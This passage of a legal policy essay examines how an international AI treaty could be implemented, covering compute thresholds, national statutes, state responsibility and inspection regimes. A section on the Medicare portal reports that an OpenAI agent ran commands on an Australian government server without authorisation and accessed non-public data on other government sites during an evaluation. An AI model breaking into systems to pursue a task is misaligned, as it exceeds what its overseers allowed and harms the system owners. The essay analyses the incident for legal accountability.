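The American criminal provisions were much less precise. Congress copied the convention's broad definition of a chemical weapon, which covers almost any toxic chemical used for a non-peaceful purpose. In 2006 and 2007 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread an arsenic compound and another chemical on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor thumb burn, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon.

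In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court threw out that conviction. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the prosecutors' reading would create "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime", and that Congress had not clearly said it wanted to take over the prosecution of local assaults, which states normally handle. A rule on training runs in large data centres is very different from a law applied to a local assault, but the main lesson for an AI statute is that if a legislature copies broad treaty language without setting its limits, judges will have to set them.

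### Counting FLOP instead of tonnes

A threshold for training compute could work much like the tonnage limits. A treaty might require developers to declare any planned training run above 10^25 FLOP and to undergo outside testing above 10^26. A regulator could estimate a run's compute beforehand from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, just as it estimates a plant's output from its capacity. An AI treaty would need more than the five days' notice required for chemicals, which is far too short for a safety test.

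Compute is also a less stable measure of danger than the weight of a chemical. A tonne of phosgene is as poisonous today as it was in 1997, but researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) examined the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. They point out that no research had linked that figure to catastrophic risk, and that the bill's supporters mostly defended it as a rough proxy for the next generation of models. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which performs better the longer it works on a user's question. The compute used at that stage, called inference compute, is not part of training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding,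 yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

It is also hard to decide what counts toward a model's total training compute. Developers once used about 99 percent of it on the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, later stages took 10 to 20 percent, according to estimates cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count those stages, the compute that generated artificial training data, and the part of a failed run that the developer repeats, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that American states would answer these questions differently, and under a treaty, countries would have the same problem. Chemical regulators had a milder version of the problem with diluted mixtures, which members of the chemical treaty settled with common guidelines.

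Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models, using a trigger such as a firm's total yearly spending on AI research or on compute. This would cover a company that develops a small but capable model. A national regulator that can demand a company's accounts could check its spending, but treaty partners would find this harder because spending leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre. An international agreement would probably work better with both company and model triggers.

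Governments need a quick way to change whatever trigger a treaty uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members amend the schedules without a new round of ratifications. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, a year after one was used to poison a former Russian spy in England, and the change took effect in 2020. Each state then had to update its own law, and five years later the OPCW was still advising governments on how to do it.

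Suppose that States A and B have both passed statutes to carry out the example agreement, but the treaty does not define training compute. Company X plans a run in State B that will use 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the first stage and 2 × 10^25 in later ones. B's statute counts all stages, so the run totals 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which crosses the threshold and makes an outside test compulsory. A's statute counts only the first stage, so X can move the run to a data centre in A and skip the test, and A can report in good faith that no run crossed the threshold. Even if A's statute covered the run, the penalty might not deter X. If A fined X at the American rate for refusing a chemical inspection, X would owe at most about $5.8 million for shutting out the regulator throughout a 120-day run, while Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

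### How many states finish the job

The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) covers the 193 parties to the chemical convention, 28 years after the convention came into force. Of these, 166 had reported implementing laws, and 27 had reported no law or sent no information. Only nine of those 27 answered that year's questionnaire. The laws of 130 parties covered all the "initial measures", the minimum for a state without declarable chemical plants. All but one of the parties had named a National Authority, which is much easier than passing a law.

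These numbers probably make the situation look better than it is. They rely on governments' own reports, and when a government did not reply, the OPCW generally left its earlier entry unchanged. They also count laws rather than prosecutions or working regulators. Some governments reported less complete laws than in previous years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping, and a few mentioned staff turnover and a lack of technical expertise. Most of these governments had accepted the duty decades earlier, so the obstacle was a lack of administrative capacity or political attention.

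The Security Council has tried to close such gaps by ordering states to act. It adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. The resolution requires states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private actors, and to control related materials, borders and exports. Most governments had no vote on it, and many complained that the Council was acting as a world legislature.

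A committee of the Council collects national reports under the resolution and offers help, but it cannot punish a state that does nothing. More than 180 states have sent at least one report, though many have not kept theirs up to date. Compliance varies within countries as well as between them, because a government can ban a weapon with a few lines in its criminal code, while accounting for dangerous materials takes inspectors and money. The resolution removed the need for each state's consent but did little to improve states' capacity to comply, and an AI version would have the same problem. A government could copy a model law on training runs within weeks, but it would need years to hire people who can tell whether a developer's figures are true.

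### The United States without a federal statute

The United States has the money and expertise for a strong regulator, so the obstacle there is mostly political. By autumn 2026 Congress had passed no general statute on frontier developers, though California, New York and Illinois had passed their own.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes later training stages as well as the first, which settles one of the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. The law puts its heaviest duties on large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. All covered developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows only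 72 hours. Neither law requires an outside test before training begins.

California's law reaches further than most state laws because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. But it cannot replace federal implementation. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and other governments would hold the federal government responsible for carrying out any AI agreement, regardless of what California did.

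Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, so Congress could replace these statutes or build on them, but it has done neither. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He can ask judges to strike down a state law, but *Medellin* suggests he could not override one himself by citing an international commitment. Bush lost that case even though he was trying to override a state's rules to honour a ruling that the United States was legally bound to obey.

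A treaty may give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. Before the First World War, Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and federal judges ruled that the matter belonged to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, to protect the birds, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden, Ray Holland, from enforcing the new law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, so was the statute needed to carry it out.

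In *Bond*, Justice Antonin Scalia attacked this reasoning because it lets a president and the Senate enlarge Congress's powers by making a treaty. The majority avoided the question by reading the chemical weapons statute narrowly, so Holmes's rule still stands. An AI statute would hardly depend on that rule, because frontier developers sell their services across the whole country and Congress may regulate interstate commerce with or without a treaty. The constitutional division of powers between Congress and the states is therefore a weak legal obstacle to a federal AI law, but the Senate's near-unanimous vote shows how strongly politicians defend the states' right to make their own AI laws.

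### Regulators under pressure

A good statute achieves little if the regulator will not enforce it. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, often because it depends on companies for information or future jobs. Politicians can also pressure a regulator to protect a favoured company. ControlAI, a campaign group, assumes in its treaty plan *A Narrow Path* that national AI regulators would have "adequate independence from political decision-making", but neither leading AI power gives its regulators much independence of this kind.

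In China, agencies answer to the Communist Party and tend to enforce rules in campaigns that start when the leadership wants action. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder publicly criticised them. Local officials can also obstruct enforcement, because they gain from growth in their own area. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces protected local factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until the central government sent inspection teams. A city that has invested in an AI company might shield it in the same way.

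Beijing has a system to build on. Since August 2023, companies have had to file with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rules exempt models used only inside a company, so the government would have to extend them to cover training. The country's civil nuclear industry is a useful precedent. Its safety regulator is part of a ministry but has developed technical competence, and China accepts some international inspections. Since no Chinese agency is independent, a treaty could instead require trained staff and records that outsiders can check.

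American regulators are more independent by law. But in March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, even though the statute lets a president remove commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty. Companies apply pressure earlier, while legislators are still writing the law. Technology firms lobbied against New York's RAISE Act. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, named the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. In December the governor agreed to a final version that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Such lobbying is legal and is not capture, but it can leave a regulator with weak powers from the start.

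Dependence on companies' expertise may be harder to fix. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work on new planes. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. The FAA had decades of experience and thousands of staff. An AI regulator would start with far less of both, and Ball and Ramakrishnan already describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government.

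## When a state must answer for what its companies do

When a company breaks a rule that its government promised to uphold, other states can bring an international claim only against the government. They must show either that the company's conduct counts in law as the state's own, which is called attribution, or that the government breached its duty of due diligence by not taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Attribution rarely works for private companies, so most claims about AI developers would rest on due diligence.

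### When a company's act counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for attributing conduct to a state in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as customary law, which applies to every state. A state answers for its organs, such as its ministries, courts, police and armed forces. It does not answer for private people or companies merely because they are its nationals or operate on its territory. Otherwise, a government would have to control everyone in the country to keep its international promises.

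Article 5 makes an exception for a company when it exercises governmental authority that the law has given it. The Commission's examples include private security firms that guard prisons. A Boeing employee probably qualifies too when certifying an aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration, but not when designing a wing. An AI company would fall under Article 5 if a statute let it approve or refuse other firms' models, but training and selling its own models would still be ordinary business, however important the models are.

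Article 8 covers a company's conduct when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. State ownership alone does not meet this test. According to the Commission's commentary, a state-owned company's conduct is not normally attributed to the state unless the state uses its shares or its control to bring about a particular result.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct by later acknowledging and adopting it as its own. In November 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Days after the seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, approved the occupation and declared that the hostages would stay until the United States met Iran's demands. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1980 that the seizure itself was not Iran's act, because nobody had shown that the militants acted for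 the state, but that the occupation became Iran's act once Khomeini approved it. Praise alone is not enough for adoption. A government would come much closer if it kept files that an AI company's agent had stolen abroad and defended the theft as its own policy.

### How much control is enough

Article 8 leaves open how closely a state must control a group. The International Court of Justice set a strict test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained, armed and organised the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held that this did not make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they were committed. The Court did hold the United States responsible for attacks on Nicaraguan ports by Latin American operatives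 whom its agents had paid and instructed.

The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999). Duško Tadić was a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against prisoners, and some of the charges depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. The appeal judges decided that "overall control" was enough for an organised, hierarchical group. A state has overall control if it funds and equips the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its military activity, even if it gives no orders about particular acts. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required specific instructions.

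The International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), and did not attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court thought that overall control might help to classify a war as international, but that it stretched the link between the conduct of a state's organs and the state's responsibility too far.

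The choice of test matters for an AI laboratory only when the state's involvement is in the middle range. The table covers a case in which a laboratory's agent breaks into a foreign government's computers.

| The government's link to the laboratory | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| It buys the laboratory's services or gives it grants | Not attributable | Not attributable |
| It owns most of the shares | Not attributable | Not attributable on that basis alone |
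| It sets the research programme and helps to plan operations, but did not order this one | Not attributable | Possibly, if the test extends to companies |
| It ordered the break-in | Attributable | Attributable |

In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. This makes it a large customer, which puts the companies in the first row. Chinese laboratories may receive state investment and have Communist Party committees, which suggests influence, but a claimant would still need evidence of the state's role in the particular act. *Tadić* might help in theory, but its judges were describing armed groups with a chain of command, and the International Court has refused to use their test even for those groups.

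AI agents raise a further problem because they may do things that nobody ordered. Under the Commission's commentary, which addresses human conduct, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private contractor does not generally take on the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. Suppose a ministry hires a laboratory to test an agent on the ministry's own network, and the agent attacks a hospital abroad. On this reasoning, the attack would probably not be the state's act unless the state controlled the operation itself. The result changes if the ministry's own staff run the agent, because Article 7 holds a state responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority. The ministry would struggle to argue that this rule covers its officials but not its software. No international court has yet decided such a case.

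### A duty to make an effort

A state may be responsible for failing to act even if it neither ordered nor controlled a company's conduct. A claim based on that failure does not require the claimant to attribute the company's conduct to the state.

The idea developed partly through disputes over pollution. In the 1920s and 1930s, a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border into Washington State, where it damaged crops and timber. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate, and in the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941 the tribunal concluded that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible although the smelter was privately owned, and set limits on the plant's emissions.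 The award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests because Canada had agreed beforehand to pay for the earlier damage.

*Corfu Channel* (1949) extended the idea beyond pollution. In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania had watched the channel so closely that nobody could have laid them without its knowledge, and it had not warned the ships. The Court described every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights. It would not presume knowledge just because the mines lay in Albania's waters. But since a victim can seldom gather evidence on another state's territory, it allowed Britain to rely on inferences and circumstantial evidence.

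Three weeks later, Britain sent minesweepers into the channel without Albania's consent to collect evidence. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, so a victim's need for evidence does not entitle it to collect that evidence on another state's territory.

The duty requires more than passing a law. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina sued over a Finnish-owned mill that Uruguay had licensed on their shared river. The Court said that due diligence involves adopting suitable rules, enforcing them with some vigilance and monitoring private operators. If an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border, the state must also ensure that its environmental impact is assessed before work begins. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the joint river commission before authorising the mill, but that Argentina had not proved that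 the mill was polluting the river in breach of their treaty. So the mill kept running, and the finding of a procedural breach was Argentina's only remedy.

The International Court applied the same reasoning to the failure to regulate companies in *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, an advisory opinion of July 2025. The judges unanimously found that customary international law, as well as the climate treaties, requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state may breach this duty by failing to pass the laws and regulations needed to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction. It is then responsible for its own failure to regulate, while the emissions are still treated as the companies' conduct.

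An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, and this one concerns the environment, but it still matters for AI. Customary international law applies even to a government that has refused to join a treaty, so staying out of an AI agreement would not end every duty to restrain companies. The opinion also makes it hard for a government to argue that it isn't responsible because it has no relevant law and so has done nothing. But someone would still have to show that custom requires states to prevent the particular kind of harm that an AI system causes. Just Security argues that the general rules of international law apply to new technologies unless states say otherwise, and suggests that due diligence can guide what both governments and companies should do about AI harms. Due diligence is therefore a reasonable starting point, though it does not settle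 how much harm counts or what precautions a government must take.

Due diligence is a duty of effort because no government can prevent every wrongful act by every company. Each government must do what one could reasonably expect given its knowledge, money and legal powers. The standard is higher for more dangerous activities and rises as scientists learn more about a risk. A government that licensed developers, checked their records and still missed a concealed training run would probably have met the standard, while one that ignored reliable warnings probably would not have.

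A claimant must therefore show that the state had a duty covering the harm, that the government knew or should have known of the risk, and that it failed to use reasonable means of reducing it. To win compensation, the claimant must also prove that this failure caused the harm. In the Srebrenica case, the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, because it had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, knew the danger and did nothing. It awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the genocide by acting. Causation would often be the hardest part to prove in an AI case, because the claimant would have to show that the home state lacked a reasonable rule and that such a rule would have stopped the particular failure.

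### The design of the Outer Space Treaty

Governments can avoid much of this argument by writing a rule like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The article also requires the state to authorise and continually supervise private activities. It was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for states, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in.

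In January 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket. The Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because the satellites might be too small to track, and it later fined the company $900,000. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty made the United States responsible for Swarm's activity in space even though its regulator had forbidden the launch. If the treaty had required only ordinary due diligence, the refusal and the fine would have been the United States' best defence.

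Under the separate Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch must pay for harm on the ground even if nobody was at fault. If several states qualify, each is liable for the whole amount. Governments pass the risk on to companies. The United States, for example, requires launch operators to buy insurance and covers part of any claim that exceeds it.

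An AI treaty that followed this approach would make each party responsible for frontier developers' activities, require a licence before a large training run and require the government to keep supervising the model afterwards. Making the home state and the host state jointly responsible, as in the Liability Convention, would stop the two governments from shifting responsibility to each other. The parties would also need to define which activities they are responsible for. A satellite remains one object with an entry in a register, but a company can release a model's weights for anyone to download. It is hard to see how its home state could supervise every copy, or why it should pay for what someone abroad did with a copy they had modified.

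The strongest argument for this design is that the victim no longer has to prove what a foreign government knew. The government also has a reason to demand safety measures and insurance, because it may have to pay. But a state that is responsible for every violation has more to lose from admitting one, so it may prefer to hide evidence that a foreign government needs. The politics are also less favourable than in 1967, when there was hardly any private space industry and the promise carried little risk. The United States and China would now be accepting responsibility for a large industry and for risks that nobody can price. They might accept a narrower clause that covered only the largest training runs, and only the period before the model's release.

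Suppose Company X runs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in its State B data centre without a test, after telling B's regulator that the run would stay below the threshold of the example agreement. State C cannot treat X's act as B's merely because the chips are in B. If the agreement requires each party to take reasonable measures to prevent untested runs, B has a good defence as long as it licensed the data centre, audited its records and punished X once it found out. If B had ignored power readings that contradicted X's report, C would have a much stronger claim. An agreement that obliged B to guarantee that no untested run took place would put B in breach as soon as the run started. A clause like Article VI would make A or B answer for X directly, and C would not need to prove that either government had been careless. If A's defence ministry had ordered the run, A could not blame X under any of these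 versions of the agreement.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government portal in June 2026 is a real test of these rules. As part of an internal evaluation, the agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). It was an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

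The most detailed record is almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the events. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. It got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). According to OpenAI, the model found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

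OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. They took the portal offline that evening and rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Anthony Albanese announced it five days later.

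Both governments' later arguments would depend on how serious the access was. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its model reached patient records, and that the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared normal. But by the time of a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government has not published the findings of its own review, so outsiders cannot check how complete these accounts are.

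### What Australia could claim from the United States

On the known facts, the agent's conduct cannot be attributed to the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and the agent was answering a question in the company's own evaluation. American defence contracts would not change that, since nothing connects them to this task. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a media release in which ministers described a company's "rogue AI agent". No public evidence suggests that the US government ordered the access or later adopted it as its own.

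Australia would also have to show that the access would have been unlawful if a state had done it. The ban on intervention covers only coercive acts, and copying statistics did not force Australia to do anything. The better argument is that entering a government server without permission violates sovereignty. States disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate binding rule for computer operations. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he could not derive such a rule from the general principle of sovereignty. France said in 2019 that unauthorised entry into French systems could itself be a violation. Germany accepts that sovereignty is a binding rule but says negligible effects do not violate it. A US Defense Department lawyer, Paul Ney, said in 2020 that not every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace breaks international law, which is close to the British view.

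The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by an international group of experts, treats sovereignty as a rule. The group considered damage to computers and interference with governmental functions, but could not agree whether access without damage violates sovereignty. The agent's test file makes Australia's case a little stronger than copying alone would, because the agent changed something on the server. But the change was small, and officials chose to take the portal offline in September to protect it. States also routinely spy on one another, and international law has no general ban on it. Even under the French view, sovereignty binds states rather than companies, so Australia would still need a way to hold the United States responsible.

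Due diligence is the only realistic route, but the two countries disagree about whether it applies. Australia has said that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful cyber act from its territory if it knows of the act and can stop it. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support such a general duty in cyberspace. A 2015 UN report, which both countries endorsed, includes the norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for such acts, but the norm is voluntary.

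Even if a court accepted the duty, Australia would struggle to prove that the United States knew about the breach. The access came in June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and no public evidence shows that any American agency knew the agent was searching Australian systems. OpenAI knew by August, but a company's knowledge does not count as its government's. If a federal agency had learned of the breach that month and kept quiet, Australia could have invoked *Corfu Channel*, where Albania's failure to warn was central to its responsibility. Proof would still be difficult because OpenAI holds the logs, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. *Corfu Channel* supports relying on inference in such cases, but Australia would still need some evidence to support the inference.

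Australia could instead argue that the United States should have required frontier developers to contain their agents and report accidents. The climate opinion makes that argument more plausible than it would have been two years earlier. The United States would answer that hacking is already a crime under American law and that nobody had foreseen this kind of incident. But by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, so a government that still does nothing will find it harder to say that it did not foresee the next one.

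The low impact would probably defeat the claim anyway. The Tallinn experts limit due diligence to operations with serious adverse consequences, and Albanese and Marles have both said this one had minor effects. A successful claim might bring only a finding of breach and a formal apology. Australia also cannot take the claim to court unless Washington agrees, because the United States no longer accepts the International Court's general jurisdiction. Countermeasures would require a prior American breach, so they depend on the same weak case. That weakness may not be the main reason for Australia's restraint, since the two countries are close military allies and Australia has other interests to protect in Washington.

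### What Australia could claim from OpenAI

Australia has more authority over the company than over the United States, because the server was on its territory. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

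The difficulty would probably be proving fault. Australia's Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data, but the offender must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. No employee appears to have meant the agent to enter the portal, and the law does not treat software as a person with intentions. Prosecutors can sometimes establish a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture tolerated or encouraged the offence. Here they would have to show that OpenAI accepted this kind of behaviour from its agents, not just that it built a model that behaved badly.

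The government is considering an offence that does not require intent. Officials suggested that a company could be guilty if its model does something harmful and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials. The proposal applies due diligence to a company instead of a state, and makes OpenAI's precautions the central issue. It would not apply to the June breach, because criminal laws are rarely retroactive.

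The government also plans a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and says it will introduce AI legislation in 2027. None of this binds developers yet, since the recommendation on incident reports is only that the government consider making them mandatory. OpenAI and Anthropic told the October inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. A reporting deadline would have addressed the 29 days OpenAI waited to report the breach, but not the time the breach went unnoticed.

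American computer crime law also allows civil claims by anyone who suffers enough loss, including foreign governments, but only if the access was intentional. Australia could sue for negligence in its own courts, but the cost of investigating and replacing an old statistics portal would probably be small next to the company's revenue. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Guardian that such companies are too rich for fines to work and that their leaders should face criminal liability.

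Australia has so far won concessions from OpenAI without any court. Albanese complained to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). Altman declined to appear at the inquiry, and Kwon flew to Sydney for it instead (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). An Australian committee could not have compelled either man to come from the United States.

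Canberra also wants frontier companies to train models in Australia, partly because it thinks this would give its agencies more "access and influence". Australian regulators could inspect a data centre on Australian soil and shut it down. Australia would also become a host state, and if an agent running there broke into another country's health portal, that country could ask what Australia had done to prevent it.

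## Checking compliance inside private companies

Australia learned from an OpenAI email that one of the company's agents had entered the country's Medicare portal. A treaty on AI would need more reliable sources than that. Many arms control treaties provide for verification, the procedures by which parties check each other's compliance. These usually combine written declarations with visits to the declared sites.

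To inspect a private company's site, a foreign inspector needs the state's permission to work on its territory and a domestic law that requires the company to admit the inspector. Domestic law can still restrict access after a government has agreed to inspections. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the government to obtain a warrant whenever a company refuses to admit inspectors. For the most intrusive kind of inspection, a judge must find probable cause, as in a criminal search.

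Even rival powers have accepted foreign inspectors at private sites. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors spent 13 years at the gate of Hercules's rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, and American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. Inspectors at both plants could examine departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no general right to look around inside the plants. Such access lasts only as long as the host state allows it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Russia halted inspections under New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits, but neither could send inspectors to check.

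### Nuclear inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state collects records from its reactors and fuel plants, whoever owns them, and reports how much nuclear material each one holds. Inspectors check the reports against their own measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, lists the agency's methods as material accounting, on-site inspection, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery. On a routine visit, inspectors may go only to agreed points in the plant, and the state can reject an individual inspector. The IAEA can request a special inspection elsewhere, but it cannot enter without the state's consent. North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

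The IAEA's inspection system was much better at checking declared sites than at finding undeclared ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting routinely. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each state is free to accept or refuse. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including firms that make certain equipment, and must admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. Iran has twice applied one voluntarily and twice stopped, most recently in 2021.

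The protocol also provides for "managed access", which lets a state limit what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, as long as they can still carry out their check. Brazil has not signed the protocol but reached a similar arrangement under its ordinary safeguards agreement. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its new Resende enrichment plant behind panels because it regarded the design as proprietary. After months of negotiation, inspectors agreed to check the equipment and uranium around the centrifuges without seeing the centrifuges. This compromise was possible because uranium is a physical material that inspectors can weigh and sample as it enters and leaves.

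Inspectors often depend on others to tell them where to look. Wasil and colleagues note that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002 and the IAEA's own inspections later confirmed the violations. The agency cannot punish anyone itself. It reports violations to its board, which can refer them to the Security Council.

An AI treaty could not divide inspection duties among countries the way the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. That treaty does not require the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, to accept inspections. Each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors, but the United States can exclude any site for national security reasons. Most frontier AI developers are in these two countries, so most inspectors under an AI treaty would have to work where nuclear inspectors do relatively little.

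### Chemical plants and the inspection nobody requests

Routine chemical inspections check what companies have declared to their governments. According to the American Chemical Society, the inspections are meant to confirm that companies are not diverting chemicals with legitimate uses into weapons. Plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals get 48 hours' notice, and those that handle Schedule 3 chemicals get five days. Government officials accompany the inspectors. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 of these industry inspections a year, mostly without dispute.

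The convention's drafters added the challenge inspection to catch cheating outside the declared plants. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another party's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Wasil and colleagues explain that the visit can begin 12 hours after notification unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. But the inspected state keeps considerable control. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they can enter the site. The state can cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, although it must then try to answer the inspectors' concerns in other ways. It can also take into account its constitutional rules on property and searches.

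No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no request has become public since. Yet the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States of breaking it at Guantánamo Bay. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites a week after the chemical attack in Douma.

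States have reason to be reluctant to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The requesting government may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and the accused state may respond with a request of its own. If inspectors are delayed for several days and then find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. The convention also offers less confrontational options. A party can ask the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation and, if doubts remain after 60 days, seek a special session of all members.

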